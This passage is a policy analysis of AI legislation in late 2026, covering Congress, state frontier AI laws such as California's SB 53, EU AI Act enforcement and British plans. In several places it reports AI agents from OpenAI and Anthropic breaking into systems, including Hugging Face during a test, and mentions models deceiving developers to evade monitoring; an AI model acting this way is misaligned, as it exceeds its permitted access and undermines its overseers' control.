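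A simpler reading is that money helps each side block what it dislikes more than it helps either side pass what it wants. Bills can be stopped at many points in Congress, which favours blocking. Opponents of preemption blocked it in 2025, and opponents of safety rules blocked those in 2026. But Trump and Johnson gave their own reasons for opposing new rules, and they might have opposed them even if nobody had spent any money.

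The totals also don't show whether spending changes votes. Donors tend to support candidates who already agree with them, so a match between money and votes is weak evidence of influence. Spending could also influence members without changing any vote, if they avoid sponsoring a bill because they fear that a super PAC will attack them. A better test would compare members who became targets with members who did not but had held similar views on AI before the spending began.

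### A Democratic Congress and a president with a veto

The Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. According to exit polls cited by Hickok and Rotenberg, more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Many of those voters may have been thinking of their electricity bills, so the result isn't quite a mandate for frontier safety rules. Newsweek also reports a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI, though the question was broad enough for almost anyone to agree with.

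A majority lets the Democrats choose committee chairs and decide which bills reach the floor. Johnson will no longer control the House schedule, and Barrasso's priorities will matter less in the Senate. Lack of floor time will then be a weaker excuse, because both candidates to lead the Senate Democrats have promised quick action on AI. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who is challenging Schumer, wants mandatory independent evaluations, liability for developers and a ban on self-improving AI that could escape human control. He would also bring back the Office of Technology Assessment. A spokesperson for Schumer told Giella that the party had been preparing an AI agenda for months and would "hit the ground running".

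Members have also proposed new bodies with very different powers. In the House, Moran and the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer are starting an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. A caucus is an informal group that can build support and share expertise but can't send a bill to the floor. It may still help, because its members can agree on a bill's text before the parties take fixed positions.

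The select committee that some House Democrats want would be stronger because it would have subpoena power, so it could force companies to hand over documents. Senator Ruben Gallego has asked for one in the Senate (Office of Senator Ruben Gallego's *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*). LaCasse reports that Democrats on committees that already oversee AI may resist the House plan, which would take attention and perhaps authority away from them.

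Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, has proposed a joint committee of both chambers, modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that Congress created in 1946. That committee could send bills to the floor of each chamber, which joint committees normally can't do. If Congress gave the new committee that power, one group of members could write a single text for both chambers, removing some veto points. For the same reason, the existing committees would have the most to lose. Van Hollen also wants a joint committee, to develop bipartisan legislation and hear from a range of experts.

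None of these bodies would change the number of votes a law needs. The Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats, according to a November letter from the Office of Senator John Hickenlooper (2026). If all 56 voted together, they would need four Republicans to end debate and 11 to override a veto, which the House would also have to override. Getting four Republican votes seems achievable, since Hawley, Thune and Cruz have all worked on AI safety bills, but getting 11 Republicans to vote against a president of their own party would be much harder.

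*The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the threat of a veto should lead to light-touch rules that address the core concerns. This prediction fits Tsebelis's theory, but the theory does not cover whether light rules would be "sensible", and Cato generally favours less regulation.

The Democrats could try to get around a veto by adding AI measures to the defence bill, which Congress passes every year. This would save floor time, and Trump would have to veto the whole bill to stop the AI measures. He vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, partly because it didn't repeal a law that protects internet companies from lawsuits over what their users post, but Congress overrode him.

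However, the leaders who negotiate the defence bill usually remove anything that could stop it from passing, as they did with preemption in 2025. A small measure, such as funding and legal authority for the testing centre, would be more likely to stay in than a duty of care for every frontier developer.

The president also wants preemption, which only Congress can reliably give him. Democrats who won the election partly on AI will not want to override state safety laws, but Trump has little reason to sign a bill that leaves those laws in place and adds federal ones. If the two sides make a deal, it may well look like the trade that Obernolte and Trahan proposed in June, with more argument over how strong the federal duties are and how many state laws they replace.

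## How state AI laws were narrowed until they could pass

The state laws that a federal deal might replace are compromises. California's and New York's frontier AI laws both grew out of stricter bills, and sponsors of earlier AI laws in other states made similar concessions. Comparing the versions shows what the sponsors gave up and, in some cases, whose agreement they got in return.

State legislators introduced nearly 150 AI bills between 2019 and 2022. Transformer counted 1,346 in 2026 alone, though the two counts may define an AI bill differently. Jacobson and colleagues found 19 AI measures that became law in the earlier period, excluding those on self-driving vehicles and data privacy. Most promoted AI, set up a study or built up the state's own expertise. Six regulated AI, and none of those dealt with frontier models. By October 2026, California, New York and Illinois had frontier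 AI laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### Idaho, Illinois and Colorado

In 2019 Idaho became the first state to pass a law on pretrial risk assessment software, which estimates the risk of releasing a defendant. The original bill required proof that the software was free of bias. At a committee hearing, one legislator denied that the bias existed. A representative of the state's defence lawyers called it "a theoretical potential problem" and said the existing bail system was the real source of unfairness. People also disagreed about whether anyone could test the software for bias.

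The sponsor, a Republican named Chaney, changed his argument during the hearing. He said "at a minimum we need to see inside the black box", and after the bill narrowly passed committee, he agreed to drop the requirement to prove fairness. The legislature then passed it unanimously. The law was still demanding, because the public could inspect every document about the software and companies couldn't refuse by claiming trade secrets.

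A well-organised industry also backed the bill. The American Bail Coalition represents companies that insure bail, and these companies lose customers when courts use software to release more people without bail. The coalition's director helped draft and amend the bill. Republican legislators who distrust regulation may still listen to an industry that AI threatens.

Illinois started with a modest law and later added to it. Its 2019 law required employers to tell applicants if AI would review their video interviews, and to get their consent. It passed with support from both parties and the Chamber of Commerce. A 2021 amendment required employers to report the race and ethnicity of their applicants and hires if they relied only on AI to decide who got an in-person interview. A small group of Republicans voted against the amendment, even though it had no enforcement provisions.

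Colorado passed a law on insurers' use of AI in 2021 and one on facial recognition in 2022. The insurance law, which was meant to prevent racial discrimination, passed on a party-line vote. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed the bill or asked for major changes. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and no academics testified.

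The facial recognition law stopped police and public schools from acquiring more of the technology while a working group developed a policy. Six academics testified, all in favour, and the bill won some Republican votes, including some from legislators who had spoken against the insurance bill.

The academics may have helped, but the opposition was also much weaker. Only two witnesses opposed the bill, one from a security industry group and one from Clearview AI, a facial recognition company with little experience of lobbying. Insurers had united against the earlier bill, but the police were divided over this one, and their chiefs' association favoured a pause. Two bills are too few to tell which of these differences mattered most.

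Jacobson and colleagues conclude that soft governance, such as notice and disclosure, is a "lowest common denominator" that both parties can accept. This describes Idaho and the first Illinois law better than it describes Colorado. Republicans opposed Colorado's insurance law even though it only made companies test themselves and report the results, with no enforcement. Yet some Republicans voted for a ban on new purchases, which is a much stricter rule. So a light rule isn't enough to win over both parties, and a strict one can still get votes from both. Support also seems to depend on who has to comply and whether the debate is about race, on which the parties already disagree.

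### The bill that California's governor vetoed

Colorado's insurance law also shows that a party in control of a state can pass a bill without the other party's votes. Democrats control California's legislature, and Governor Gavin Newsom is a Democrat, so Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, didn't need Republican votes for his frontier AI bill, SB 1047. It passed the Assembly 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9 in August 2024, according to an encyclopedia article, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

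Newsom vetoed it a month later. Newsom (2024), in his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, gave three main reasons:

- The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. This could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.
- It took no account of where a model was used. A large model would face strict standards even when it did something basic, whether or not it handled sensitive data or important decisions.
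- It was not based on enough evidence about what AI systems can do and how they are changing.

Newsom rejected some other common objections. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and said a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

Senator Scott Wiener replied that the veto message criticised the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. According to his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he would have welcomed the governor's comments earlier, "when there was time to make changes to the bill". The governor had plenty of time to comment. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) shows that the bill's main features, including safeguards for powerful models and a state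 oversight body, were public by March. If the governor's staff had said in the spring what he would sign, Wiener could have decided whether to accept it. But a governor may prefer not to commit himself until he sees how the politics turn out.

The state's chamber of commerce welcomed the veto, saying the bill would have stifled innovation (CalChamber (2024)). Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that OpenAI and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, praised Newsom's decision. One of the bill's sponsors, Economic Security California Action, blamed the veto on the technology industry's power.

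Industry insiders on both sides, members of Congress and Hollywood celebrities lobbied Newsom's office, according to KQED, a California broadcaster. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, told KQED that many people in Sacramento, the state capital, can't judge how such a bill would affect the industry. With so many companies warning of harm, he said, "maybe the safer step is just vetoing". This is a guess about Newsom's motives, but it suggests one way a lack of expertise can favour the status quo, since officials who can't tell real warnings from exaggerated ones may treat both as real.

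### What changed between SB 1047 and SB 53

Wiener introduced a new bill, SB 53, in 2025, and Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto. The table compares the final texts of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) and *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models that take more than 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing to train, and of some large modifications; also operators of big computing clusters | Developers of models that take more than 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those with over $500 million in annual revenue |
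| Testing | Assess before use or release whether the model could cause critical harm; no use or release if the risk is unreasonable | Publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise the results for each new model |
| Audits | Independent audit every year from 2026 | None, but large developers must say how far outside evaluators were involved |
| Shutdown | Ability to shut the model down promptly, in place before training starts | None |
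| Liability | Duty to take reasonable care; the attorney general could sue for damages and court orders | No duty of care, but a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk |
| Incident reports | To the attorney general within 72 hours | To the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days; to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
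| Whistleblowers | Employees, including contractors and unpaid advisers who work on critical risks | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation | $1 million per violation |

In SB 53, Wiener kept the disclosure duties and dropped most of the provisions that would have let the state judge whether a model was safe. SB 1047 would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models that would have had to approve changes to the compute threshold. SB 53 has no such board, and although the state's technology department will review the definitions every year from 2027, it can only recommend changes.

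The fines fell sharply. Under SB 1047, the fine for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could have reached $100 million for a model whose computing cost $1 billion. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the minimum annual revenue of a "large" developer. Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents, but only large ones can be fined.

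SB 53 isn't weaker in every respect. Large developers have to send the state regular summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. They also have to follow the framework they publish, so the attorney general can now enforce promises that were voluntary in 2024. But each company writes its own framework. The law lists ten subjects the framework has to cover, including security and the use of outside testers, but sets no minimum standard for most of them, so a company can limit its obligations by promising less. If it weakens a promise later, it has to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

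The concessions continued during 2025. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), but legislators removed this requirement even though it was more than four years away. Later changes replaced a detailed safety protocol with the more general framework, sent incident reports to the emergency services office instead of the attorney general, and limited the new whistleblower protections to certain employees. But they also added the summaries on internal use and extended some duties to smaller frontier developers. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the bill became weaker after the technology industry lobbied against it.

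### Whose agreement the changes won

The important difference between SB 53 and SB 1047 was that the governor signed SB 53. The changes did not win Wiener more votes in the legislature. The Senate passed SB 53 by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), almost the same result as for SB 1047. The law firm Fisher Phillips reports an Assembly vote of 45 to 7, which was fewer votes against than in 2024 but no more in favour.

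Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. SB 1047 had enough votes in the Senate but was six short of the 54 needed in the Assembly, so Newsom was the veto player whose agreement mattered most. Tsebelis's theory predicts that a sponsor in this position will make concessions until the last reluctant player accepts.

Newsom's stated objections to SB 1047 were a poor guide to which concessions would work. He had criticised the bill for covering only the largest models, but SB 53, which he signed, has the same compute threshold and adds a revenue test. It still exempts small, specialised models and applies regardless of where a model is used. A bill that followed the veto message literally might have regulated small models in hospitals and courts. Wiener instead kept the scope much the same and made the duties lighter.

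Newsom's demand for evidence may have been sincere, since he had commissioned an expert report that came out before SB 53 passed. Industry may also have objected less strongly to SB 53, which was a lighter bill. SB 53 differed from the vetoed bill in so many ways that nobody can tell which change persuaded him. An adviser who wants to know what an official will accept should read the official's reasons for rejecting the last bill and also ask for comments on a draft of the next one.

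### How the expert report became law

In September 2024 Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace to help California develop an approach to AI. Their final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, came out in June 2025. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach and set out eight principles. It didn't support or oppose any particular bill.

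Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, says SB 53 adopts key elements of the report. The match is closest on disclosure.

| What the report recommended | What SB 53 did |
|---|---|
| Companies should publish information about their systems, to clear standards | Requires published frameworks and a report on each new model, but leaves companies much choice over the content |
| Whistleblowers need clear protection | Protects employees who work on critical risks |
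| Outside parties should evaluate models, with legal protection for doing so | Requires large developers to disclose the role of outside evaluators, but requires no evaluation and gives evaluators no new protection |
| A reporting system should collect harmful events | Requires confidential incident reports, with an anonymised public summary every year from 2027 |
| Thresholds should fit the goal of a rule and change when necessary | Uses compute and revenue, with a yearly review, but leaves changes to the legislature |

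The report looked at consumer products and energy and found that independent checks of companies' safety claims were valuable, but SB 53 relies more on trusting companies. Its only such check is the attorney general's power to sue over false statements or broken promises.

The report's influence on SB 53 is unusually easy to see. The law cites the group behind the report, and one of its opening findings repeats a sentence from the report's fourth principle word for word. That influence is much more direct than the gradual kind Weiss called "enlightenment".

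It probably helped that Newsom had asked for the report himself, so it addressed a question he cared about. Its draft reviewers included both Yoshua Bengio, who had supported SB 1047, and Arvind Narayanan, a critic of catastrophe forecasts, which probably helped too. In Cash and colleagues' terms, the report was salient, credible and legitimate. Another likely advantage was that Wiener was ready to turn its principles into law, whereas the *International AI Safety Report* had no single legislator waiting to do that.

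However, general principles leave the hard choices to politicians. A bill requiring annual audits would have fitted the report at least as well as SB 53 does. The report gave Newsom respectable reasons to sign a transparency law, but it didn't make signing one without audits awkward.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was also narrowed. The version legislators were considering in early 2025 combined published safety protocols with annual outside audits, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. The bill the legislature passed in June no longer included the audits, but it still barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as SB 1047 had. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

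Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended law is much closer to SB 53. It drops the ban on releasing dangerous models and cuts the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. But it keeps a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and creates an office within New York's financial regulator to oversee large developers.

California's compromise seems to have become a starting point for other legislatures. New York adopted the same maximum fine for a first violation. The Obernolte-Trahan draft in Congress used SB 53's maximum fine and both of its reporting deadlines. Copying an existing law saves drafting time and lets companies use one set of procedures. It can also carry a concession made to one governor into laws outside his state.

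### Compliance and enforcement in 2026

There is little public evidence yet on whether these laws have succeeded or failed. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, but the state's first annual summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports aren't due until 2027, and the incident reports themselves are exempt from its public records law. New York's law doesn't take effect until January 2027.

The Hugging Face break-in was the first big test. In August, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation, and at the end of September he subpoenaed OpenAI. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says the department was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law.

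California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November in a state court in San Francisco (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026). He alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The suit accuses OpenAI of deceptive safety claims and calls the company a public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026). Public nuisance law is much older and lets a government act against conduct that interferes with the public's health or safety. The court has not yet ruled on the allegations.

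The case shows that a state doesn't need a frontier AI law to take an AI company to court. It also shows why SB 53's supporters were wise to include a clause that adds its duties to those in other laws rather than replacing them. A company can't defend itself against a nuisance claim simply by showing that it published a framework.

On a plain reading, SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the break-in. The law defines a "critical safety incident" in four ways. Two require death or bodily injury. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. The last covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Lawyers could disagree about whether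 the agents' behaviour met those conditions.

SB 1047's definition would have fitted the break-in better. Developers would have had to report any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm because a model acted on its own or because important controls failed, even if nobody was hurt. The change to this definition is easy to miss, but it may turn out to be one of the more important differences between the bills, because governments need reports of near misses to act before a disaster.

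In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company had obvious reasons to look cooperative while the state was investigating it. Still, the request makes it harder for other companies to argue that any addition to SB 53 would ruin the industry.

### A first step or a substitute

People who want strong rules disagree about whether to accept laws like these. The argument for accepting them is that disclosure gives officials evidence for better rules later, which is also the argument Casper and colleagues make for process rules. The American Enterprise Institute, which generally favours light regulation, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

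Illinois gives this argument some support. Its law on AI in hiring first required notice and consent, and two years later the state added a duty to report data on race. A Republican who supported the addition called it "dipping our toe in the water". The Obernolte-Trahan draft also combined disclosure rules that states had already passed with the outside audits that California and New York had dropped. That would have been harder if states had not passed the simpler rules first.

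The opposing argument is that a weak law can protect companies more than the public. In Illinois, Representative Flowers, a Democrat, warned that telling job applicants about AI might do nothing about racial discrimination but would give employers cover to use the software. Jacobson and colleagues think some Republicans may have supported light rules for that cover, since a notice requirement implies that the state approves of the technology. Democrats may have voted for the same rules as a step towards stricter ones. The researchers call this agreement a "pseudo-consensus", which may break down when someone proposes stricter rules.

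Frontier AI laws also risk delaying further legislation. A governor who has signed an AI safety law can say that the problem is under control, and legislators may turn to other subjects. SB 53 also blocks cities and counties from adopting their own rules on catastrophic risks from frontier developers. If Congress copied the states' disclosure rules and overrode their laws, it could be several years before any further rules passed.

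Neither side can prove its case from the existing examples. Illinois shows that a light law can be strengthened later, but its law is the only one that Jacobson and colleagues followed through an amendment. A better test would be to track many light AI laws for five or ten years and count how many were strengthened, left alone or repealed. It would also need to include similar states that rejected a light law, to see whether they ended up with a stricter one or with nothing.

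The value of the first step also depends on what officials learn from it. Legislators may learn very little from a summary that combines a few companies' incidents and leaves out the companies' names. Individual reports would be much more useful, and the emergency services office can pass them to the legislature, the governor and the federal government. But if the definition leaves out most near misses, the office may have few reports to pass on.

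California's realistic alternative to SB 53 in 2025 was probably another year without a law, because Newsom had already vetoed SB 1047 and the Assembly had lacked the votes to override him. That made SB 53 worth accepting for anyone who thought some disclosure was better than none and that the legislature would return to the subject. Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so the next attempt to add audits or a broader definition of an incident will go to a different governor, who may object to different things.

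## Putting rules into practice in the European Union and the United Kingdom

California's frontier AI law lets each company write its own safety framework, partly because the governor had vetoed a stricter bill. Winning votes has been less of a problem in Europe. The European Union passed a binding law on the most capable models in 2024, but had only begun to enforce it by late 2026. The British government normally controls a majority in Parliament and has one of the world's strongest AI testing teams, but still had no AI bill.

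### A law that was already on its way

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws and enforces some of them, published its plan for the AI Act in 2021. The plan sorted uses of AI by risk, banning a few, setting strict rules for some and requiring very little of the rest. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, didn't fit this scheme, because one model could have thousands of uses. But the European Parliament and the Council of national governments, which both have to approve a law, were still working on the text, so they could add rules for such models without starting again. Kingdon's theory predicts this advantage for people who have a proposal ready when an issue gets attention.

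Companies could also lobby while the text was still being negotiated. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) traces how it changed. In March 2023, Parliament's two lead negotiators proposed treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. By June, Parliament had settled on separate and lighter duties for the underlying models. Microsoft then asked governments to drop references to independent experts and to exempt models that were not on the market. Meta sent governments a 134-page document with its own wording for dozens of articles.

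The group, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, also counted the meetings on AI that senior Commission officials had held in 2023. Of the 97 meetings, 84 (87%) were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics or research institutes. A later article by Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) gives industry's share for the same year as 78% without explaining the difference, so the exact share is uncertain, but industry had most of the meetings on either figure.

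A count of meetings can't show who persuaded whom. Officials needed technical facts that only developers had, and some governments had their own reasons to want light rules. France, for instance, hoped its start-up Mistral would become a European rival to OpenAI. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* argues that negotiators "severely watered down" most of the binding duties on general-purpose models in a 36-hour session in December 2023. Even so, the final Act gives officials stronger powers over frontier developers than California's or New York's law does.

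### From broad duties to a Code of Practice

Under the AI Act, developers of models with "systemic risk" must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act leaves most of the detail on how to do this to a Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply.

Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code, with comments from more than 1,000 participants. One of the experts, Yoshua Bengio, also led the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The group held separate workshops with the companies that build the models. It published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and the final version in July 2025, about two months late.

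Most safety recommendations need an official to turn them into rules, but the experts who drafted the Code wrote the rules themselves, which researchers rarely get to do. For example, the Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code sets deadlines for doing so, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

Early drafts required every developer of such a model to assess large-scale discrimination, among other risks. The final version requires them to assess only four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also consider whether other risks, including threats to fundamental rights, are serious enough to include. American state committees, by contrast, paid far more attention to discrimination than to loss of control.

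*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the Act, but it has to show that it does so in some other way. By contrast, a company that stays out of President Trump's voluntary testing scheme has no such underlying duty.

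### Late standards and postponed rules

The Act also sets rules for "high-risk" AI in areas such as hiring, education and medical devices. Technical standards were supposed to supply the detail for these rules. A company that follows an official European standard can presume that it meets the matching part of the law. In May 2023 the Commission asked the main European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to finish the standards by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and the work continued into 2026.

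The timetable was optimistic from the start. The Commission requested the standards more than a year before the Act was final, so the experts started work while the text was still changing. Many of them are volunteers from companies, and they have to reach a consensus among national standards bodies. They also had to address fundamental rights, which most product standards don't cover.

The Code took only about ten months, largely because a small group controlled the text. Companies and charities could comment on passages they disliked, but they couldn't hold up the whole document until those passages changed. A legislator who wants technical detail quickly might therefore prefer a small expert group to a standards committee, though people who feel left out may not accept the result.

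Late standards strengthened the case for delaying the law, since companies would otherwise have had to follow rules that nobody had spelled out. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments, the AI Omnibus, which moved the main high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. Fears about Europe's competitiveness also slowed the Act, according to New York Times reporting summarised in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026).

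The Omnibus left the duties on general-purpose models in place. It also added a ban, from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content showing people who have not consented. As with the US Senate's deepfake bill, legislators wary of regulating AI in general still acted against a harm with identifiable victims.

### What the AI Office can do, and what it has done

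Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not investigate or fine them. Its AI Office gained those powers on 2 August 2026. *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026) and *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) describe the main powers, which the table lists.

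| Power | Reported use by late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Request documents and information | Several rounds of questions since August |
| Get access to a model and evaluate it | None |
| Order a developer to reduce a risk or correct a problem | None |
| Remove a model from the EU market | None |
| Fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | None |

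The percentage determines the maximum fine once a company's turnover passes €500 million. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, whereas California's law caps fines at $1 million per violation.

The office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, says officials had been very cooperative until then (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The office asked some developers of the most advanced AI how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. It asked more than 30 companies about copyright. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can issue a further request and then fine it (Euractiv, *L'UE demande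 aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

Officials also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins by their AI agents. The two companies had already volunteered some documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews. In November the Commission asked for more information, including the number of incidents, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

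It isn't clear that the Act covers these incidents. The New York Times reports that the law generally exempts testing done before a model's release, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Microsoft asked for a similar exemption in 2023, but lobbying may not be the reason for this one. EU product law usually applies once a company puts a product on the market, and the Act does the same. This works well for products like toasters, but an AI model can harm other companies before its release.

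California's law may have failed to cover the break-in for a different reason, which is that nobody was hurt. Anyone drafting a reporting rule could check for both gaps by asking whether it would cover the Hugging Face case.

The office is also small for its job. A Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 staff, including 38 on the AI safety team and 34 on the regulation and compliance team. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, but they depend on the EU's budget for 2027. Eight think tanks want an enforcement team of 160 people by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026).

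National authorities, which will enforce most of the high-risk rules, have been slow as well. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point. The figure comes from a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

A small staff makes it hard to check what companies report. In an open letter described by Uuk, three European organisations complain that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They ask the EU to build up its ability to verify these declarations, for example by checking how much computing power a company used and what its tests found. They also want officials to go beyond asking questions and use their stronger powers.

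Political caution may be another reason they haven't. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences. By late September, the Commission's leaders had not decided whether to regulate AI more strictly, because of the possible economic and geopolitical damage. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

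A shortage of staff would have different effects from caution. Evaluating a frontier model takes many experts, so a small office might put it off even if its leaders were keen. Sending a second, firmer request for information takes few people. If companies keep giving incomplete answers and the Commission still doesn't insist on full ones, caution is the better explanation. But four months is too short to tell, since a careful investigation would probably take longer.

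### The British bill that kept slipping

The Labour Party won the British election of July 2024 with a manifesto that promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. At first, ministers planned only to turn the companies' voluntary testing agreements into legal duties and make the country's testing institute more independent of government.

In 2025 British ministers delayed the bill for at least a year because they wanted a broader one that also covered copyright. Musicians, publishers and film-makers wanted payment when companies trained AI on their work, and AI companies didn't want to pay. Rules on dangerous models therefore had to wait on a largely unrelated dispute. In California, by contrast, Wiener got his law passed by removing provisions from the bill.

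The AI Security Institute already had a large technical team, so a lack of experts can't explain the delay. The institute's success may have made a law seem less urgent, since companies were already giving the institute access voluntarily. Ministers may also have worried that new duties would damage those relationships or annoy the Trump administration. It is hard to tell from outside how much each of these motives mattered.

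*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the UK government was still struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. People outside the government who want a bill also disagree. In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for legislation, but its main concerns were discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get a remedy when AI harms them. A bill could address harms like these, such as an AI system wrongly refusing someone benefits, without covering frontier risks such as loss of control, or the reverse. The government's reply to the committee was due by 14 November but had not appeared by 17 November.

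### International principles first

On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that people must remain able to direct advanced AI. He plans to use Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. It would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). The government would seek this agreement before introducing a dedicated AI bill at home (Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026)).

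There is a reasonable case for this order. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so a British law would reach them mainly through what they sell in Britain, a much smaller market than the EU. A company that disliked the rules could release its models in Britain later, or not at all. It would have less reason to do so if other countries had the same rules. Shared rules would also do more than a British law alone to reduce the danger, since an AI agent that escapes in California can break into computers in Manchester.

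The drawback is that Burnham has moved the question from a Parliament where the government has a majority to the G20, where governments decide by consensus. President Trump opposes strict regulation of AI, so Tsebelis's theory would predict no agreement or a weak one. G20 agreements also aren't binding, so Parliament would still have to pass a law to make companies follow the principles.

Britain has been selective about which international efforts it joins. *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* (Wingate, 2026) reports that in September Britain had not signed a declaration led by Finland that called for human control of AI and mandatory rules before release. More than 20 countries had joined, including Germany and Canada. Burnham was presenting Britain as an "honest broker" at the time (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*) and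 may have thought that signing would make it harder to bring in the United States. Staying out could also be a way to avoid a commitment. An early draft of the compact would help settle this by showing whether Britain wants duties as firm as those in Finland's declaration.

In early December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia made another set of voluntary promises by signing ten principles for responsible AI. The principles grew out of a meeting with King Charles III at Dumfries House in Scotland and were drafted by the Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit organisation (LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). They may be useful as a statement of what the companies find acceptable, but Britain already had voluntary cooperation and still lacks a way to make unwilling companies cooperate.

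### Comparing the two cases

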